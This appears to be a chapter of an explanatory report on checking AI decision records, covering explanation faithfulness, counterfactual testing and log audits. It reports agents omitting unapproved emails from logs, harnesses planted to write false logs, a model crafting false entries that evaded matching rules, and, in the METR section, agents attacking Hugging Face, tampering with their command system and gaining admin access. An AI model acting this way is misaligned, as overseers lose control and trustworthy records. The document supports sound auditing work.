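An incomplete explanation can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps others predict its decision in a similar case. The study covered 18 models and used 7,000 pairs of such cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five predictor models saw a tested model's answer to the first case in a pair and predicted its answer to the second, once with its explanation and once without.

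The explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The researchers divided each gain by the largest possible gain:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, a rise from 75% to 83% is 8 of a possible 25 points, or 32%. On this scale, the results ranged from 11% to 37%.

A plausible explanation might help predictors even if it is false, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The gain fell slightly in all five families, from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. The consistent drop is good evidence that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks, but about nine-tenths of the benefit came from information that another model could have supplied.

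Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation was that it would not take active measures, but when the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

Explanations may also help people predict a model's answers. They did in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), although the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers had changed the questions. The explanations also made participants more confident, which could be harmful as well as helpful if one explanation in ten is misleading.

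This evidence is consistent with the hidden factors in the loan study. If the postcode changes the result in a few of every hundred applications, a reader who knows only about cash flow can still predict nearly all the decisions correctly. An explanation can therefore be a good guide to the lender's decisions in general and still leave out the factor that matters most to a few applicants.

### Where counterfactual tests go wrong

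Changing only one thing in an application is hard. In the loan study, the researchers used one pair of applications for a holiday loan to compare casual and formal language. The casual version asks for money to relax and have "some great times", while the formal one describes a holiday for the applicant's family. The model approved the formal version, but the mention of family may have affected the decision. In the bakery's application, the council's notice about the roadworks probably names the street, so a new postcode would contradict it, and the system might refuse the application because of the mismatch. Changing the whole address and the notice would avoid this but would alter several facts at once.

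Some altered applications are also too strange to be informative. Mayne and colleagues found that one way of generating medical variants, based on the method in *Walk the Talk?*, produced patients with inconsistent details, so they used pairs of real cases that differed in no more than two features. A lender could similarly compare past applicants who are similar except for their postcode, though real applicants usually differ in other ways that the file doesn't show.

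Changing one factor at a time can miss factors that work together. If the system can infer the district from either the postcode or the street name, changing just one of them may have no effect, and the lender will wrongly conclude that the district doesn't matter. Or the postcode may matter only when cash flow is weak, in which case a test on 1,000 strong applications would show no effect. The lender should include borderline cases and change some related factors together.

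A negative result is also weak evidence because these tests miss many small effects. If the lender repeated the postcode test with 1,000 new pairs and 40 candidates, it would miss a true shift of 2.8 points about a third of the time. *Biases in the Blind Spot* repeated the loan search five times on one model and found the gender effect every time but the ethnicity effect only twice. No two runs found effects in opposite directions.

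The cost is modest for a bank. The study cost $5,043 in model fees, or about $97 per finding. Testing one model on 1,000 applications with 100 candidate factors would cost between $90 and $550, by the paper's estimate. Testing a single disputed decision costs much less, but the lender needs the original inputs and the same version of the model, which a supplier may withdraw.

The most serious limit is that the method can test only the factors that a person or the helper model suggests. The helper model will miss some. It might propose gender and religion but never the day of the week or the order of the documents. The lender can extend the search by adding everything in the better record's list of unused material, which includes the postcode.

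## Checking the record against logs the decider did not write

The list of unused material in the bakery's better record can suggest factors to test, but the lender's system wrote that list too. If the system had left the postcode off the list, or had written "searched the application folder only" without searching anywhere, a reviewer who had only the record couldn't have known.

The same is true of the false labelling record that Brandes wrote, which passed every check although it differed from the true record in 15 values. To catch it, someone would have to compare its votes with those in the annotation platform's own log.

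### Two histories with the same log

Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a log has the same weakness when its writer leaves something out. Suppose a firm requires a person to approve every email its AI agent sends.

1. In one history, the agent sends emails A and B, both with approval, and logs both.
2. In another history, it also sends email C, which nobody approved. It logs A and B but not C.
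3. The two logs are identical, so any method that reads only the log must reach the same verdict on both histories.
4. "Every email had approval" is wrong about the second history, and "some email had no approval" is wrong about the first. The only verdict that is never wrong is that the log can't settle the question.

Reading the two logs more carefully wouldn't help, because they don't differ. But every outgoing email passes through the firm's mail gateway, which would have an entry for C.

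The proof covers only methods that must never be wrong. A reviewer can still judge that one history is more likely than another, as in the lease example. But that calculation required knowing how often the system omits things, which nobody can learn from the record under review.

Readers also miss changes that they could in principle detect. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of coding agents, which are usually written by the harness, the program that runs the agent's tool calls. They altered one passage in each of 115 logs and checked that a model shown both versions couldn't reliably pick out the altered one. The best of three model readers identified 49% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Panels of three people identified 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

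Omissions were even harder to detect. Dai and colleagues asked two models directly whether certain logs were faithful. One model rejected 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest logs. The other rejected 8 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones.

### Making "our logs are complete" checkable

A lender might tell the bakery's lawyer that its logs are complete. Zhao would call this claim auditable only after someone has specified four things. The auditor should agree on them before reading any records. The right-hand column applies them to the lender.

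| What to specify | The lender's claim |
|---|---|
| The policy and its version | Logging policy, version 2: the lending system logs every document it opens |
| The actions and period covered | All documents opened for small business loans in September 2026 |
| The records needed, who writes each one, and whether the auditor can get them | The lending system's log, and the access log of the document store, which another company runs |
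| The decision rule | Compare the two logs and give one of three verdicts |

The claim is *supported* if the store's log covers every opening and each one has a matching entry in the lender's log. It is *contradicted* if the store's log records the system opening any document that is missing from the lender's log. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

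The lender's claim is much easier to contradict than to support, because a single entry missing from the lender's record is enough to contradict it. If the store's log also has gaps, a reviewer can still use it to contradict the claim, but not to support it.

The rewritten claim is also narrower than the original. In Zhao's invented example, "a person approves every external email" becomes a claim about emails with attachments, sent in one month, under one version of a policy. Narrowing the claim makes it possible to check, but a lender could choose a scope so small that a verdict of "supported" means very little. Readers of the verdict should compare the rewritten claim with the lender's original.

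Zhao borrowed the approach from financial auditing, where auditors trace payments from outside sources into a company's books to find any that are missing. The paper does not test how well the approach works for AI agents.

### Integrity and completeness

Companies often respond to doubts about their logs by making them "tamper-proof". In a hash chain, each log entry includes a hash of the one before, which is a short code calculated from that entry's text. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A digital signature shows who supplied the entries.

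These methods protect the log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed it since it was written, but they don't ensure completeness, meaning that it included everything in the first place. An event that nobody logged doesn't break the chain. In one of Zhao's examples, a signed and chained log of three emails passes every check, but the mail gateway shows four. Whoever controls the log can also change it and rebuild the whole chain without being detected, unless another party holds a copy of an earlier hash, called a checkpoint.

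Zhao cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of a coding harness called aider and then made the harness write false logs. In 14 runs the harness left the model's first reply out of the log. In another 14 it added a paragraph, which the model never wrote, reporting that all the tests had passed. All 28 logs passed the hash chain check.

Dai and colleagues also kept a second log outside the harness. It recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, every process that started, and every file that changed. Comparing the two logs exposed all 28 falsifications and raised no false alarms on 28 honest logs from the same harness.

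The hash chain scored zero because of a known limit, which is that it protects whatever the harness writes, true or not. The outside log's perfect score came from an easy test that used one simple harness and two kinds of falsehood planted by the researchers. They also ran harder tests on altered copies of logs.

| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five log formats, new logs | 109 of 115 | 1 or 37 of 115, depending on the exemptions |
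| Three log formats, rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The exemptions cover text that a harness can legitimately write without sending it to the model. In the first test, the researchers added some exemptions after reading the logs, which reduced the false alarms from 37 to 1, so the second test is better evidence.

The outside log also revealed omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several together, the harness rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Mainly for this reason and one other, SWE-agent's logs were missing 37 of the 412 tool calls in one set of runs, though each log looked complete.

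An outside log can be wrong if it records events at only one point. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the log of messages to the model contained the same false result as the harness's own log. But the outside log also recorded the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, and this revealed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred.

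Few organisations could make such a comparison today. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Language models assessed the frameworks, but two models from different companies agreed that none keeps such a record.

### Finding independent records

The reviewer of the bakery's refusal starts by listing the systems the lender's software had to use, because each may have kept its own log.

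| Event | Who else may have logged it | What the log could show |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a document | The document store | Which of the bakery's papers the system opened, and when |
| Calling an outside tool | The credit agency | Whether the system requested a credit report |
| Sending text to the model | The model's supplier | What the model received |
| Approving an action | The server that issues permissions | Whether a person approved it beforehand |
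| Sending the refusal | The mail gateway | When the letter left |

How independent a log is depends on whose account is in doubt. If the lender's auditors suspect only the lending team, a log kept by the IT department is probably good enough. If the bakery sues the lender, the IT department works for the defendant, so the credit agency's log is better evidence.

The model supplier's copy is especially useful because the lender can't change it. For 84 runs, Dai and colleagues retrieved the supplier's copies of all 708 model calls within a day, and each matched their outside log exactly. For two harnesses they tested later, the supplier returned only 426 of 584 calls. The lender should therefore request copies early and shouldn't assume that a missing copy means no call was made.

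Reviewers also need to check which system recorded an approval. In Zhao's email example, the agent's chat window logged that a user had confirmed a message, but the server that issues permissions had no approval for it. The policy required the server's approval, so this one email contradicted the firm's claim.

### Matching the bakery's record

Suppose the document store sends the reviewer its access log and a list of everything it held on the bakery. The system issued the refusal at 10:42. The times below are invented.

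| Document in the store | When the system opened it | Covered by the poor record? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank statements | 10:39:50 | Yes, as cash flow |
| Credit report | 10:40:05 | Yes, as existing debt and payment history |
| Applicant's valuation | 10:40:20 | Yes, as collateral |
| Covering note, which blames the roadworks for the loss | 10:40:35 | No |
| Council notice about the roadworks | 10:40:41 | No |
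| Landlord's letter, which gives the length of the lease | Never | No |

The reviewer compares the record and the log in both directions. To check the record against the log, the reviewer confirms that the system opened a source for each factor before the decision. If a source has no entry in the log, the system may have invented the factor or used a saved copy of the document. All four factors in the poor record pass this check.

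Every document that the log lists as opened should also appear in the record. The covering note and the council notice don't, so the system retrieved the explanation for the loss, but it is missing from the record.

Neither comparison reveals the landlord's letter, because it is missing from both the record and the access log. The reviewer finds it only in the list of documents held. A reviewer should always ask for that list, since an access log can't show what the system should have opened but didn't.

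The reviewer can now tell the two omissions apart, and can ask the lender to reconsider the decision after reading the landlord's letter and to explain how it assessed the roadworks. If the lender had written the better record, the log would support the record's entry that the system did not find the lease.

Each entry in the outside log should match only one entry in the decision record. Otherwise, a lender's record could list two credit checks when the agency logged only one, and both would match. Dai and colleagues gave a model their matching rules and asked it to add false entries that the rules would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same log got past the original rules. A stricter rule that allowed only one match per outside entry caught all 50 attempts in the second round after a small repair. In one format, it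 also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 logs that had no false entries.

Timestamps can rule out some explanations. If the system had first opened the council notice at 10:45, the notice couldn't have affected a refusal issued at 10:42, and the system might have opened it only to write a better record. Before relying on small time differences, the reviewer should find an event that both systems logged and check whether their clocks agree.

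If a lender has made thousands of decisions, the reviewer can match a random sample instead. If the reviewer picks 100 openings from the store's log and finds all of them in the lender's log, the share of missing entries is probably below 3%. If 3% were missing, a sample of 100 would include at least one missing entry about 95% of the time. The sample has to come from the store's log, because a sample from the lender's log can't include entries the lender left out.

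### What the logs can't settle

The finding that the system never opened the landlord's letter depends on the store's log being complete and on the letter's contents having no other way to reach the system. For example, a clerk might have pasted them into the application. To settle this, the reviewer could search for the length of the lease in the supplier's copy of the text sent to the model.

A log may also not show who acted if people share the system's account. The mail gateway in Zhao's example couldn't show who sent the fourth email, because people used the agent's account too. If loan officers at the lender use the system's account to open documents, a log entry for the council notice might mean only that one of them read it.

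Sometimes the log that would settle a question no longer exists. Zhao's firm loses an hour of approval logs while moving to new storage, so nobody can tell whether a person approved one of the emails. Zhao treats the lost log as a separate failure but doesn't count the email as a violation, since someone may have approved it.

Even a complete log that shows the system opening a document doesn't prove that the system considered it, because software may shorten the text before it reaches the model. Dai and colleagues found that one harness, cline, cut some tool outputs at 8,000 characters before sending them to the model but kept the full text in its own log. A reader of that log would think the model had received text that it never got.

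Even if the whole council notice reached the model, it may not have affected the result. The logs don't record whether it did, so the reviewer needs a counterfactual test to find out. An unopened document is much stronger evidence that a factor was missed, because a model can't weigh contents it never received in any form.

| Claim about the refusal | Verdict from the logs |
|---|---|
| The system opened the landlord's letter | Contradicted, if the store's log is complete |
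| The system opened the council notice | Supported, if nobody else uses its account |
| The system gave the roadworks some weight | Undecidable |
| The postcode had no effect on the refusal | Undecidable; the supplier's copy shows only that the model received it |

### Records that people change

People alter records too. One respondent to the survey by Chappidi and colleagues had seen people make "mass changes to information so that it fits their KPI requirements" (their performance targets) and reverse them after the audit. Chappidi and colleagues also list falsification among the ways staff might resist record-keeping, but this is their own general account. Brandes cites the survey as evidence that some respondents described falsified records, which slightly overstates what it reports. The survey doesn't show how common such changes are.

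Integrity checks can help detect this kind of change. If an outside party stores a hash of the lender's records every night, an auditor can hash the records received and compare the result with a hash from before the audit began. The two would differ if someone had changed 400 old refusals for the week of the audit, even if they planned to change them back. The comparison wouldn't reveal a record that was false from the start.

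### METR's investigation at OpenAI

Outside reviewers faced many of these problems in July and August 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research.

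OpenAI gave the researchers two main sets of records. One was a copy of 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up without permission. The other was about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought. The researchers could ask for more data but couldn't retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI had first given them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, and provided the larger set after they pointed out that their data was incomplete.

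The researchers could check the message board against the agents' transcripts because both recorded the same events. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this, they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The transcripts also fit Hugging Face's own report that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

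At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, showed an agent running one command when it had run another. The agents had found a way to replace part of the system that carried out their commands. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out having missed subtler ones.

METR also couldn't rule out that agents had changed the message board. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to computers that ran the board, and OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR thought significant changes were unlikely, but it had no transcripts from those last days to check.

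Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time, and METR wasn't confident that it would have detected deliberate deception.
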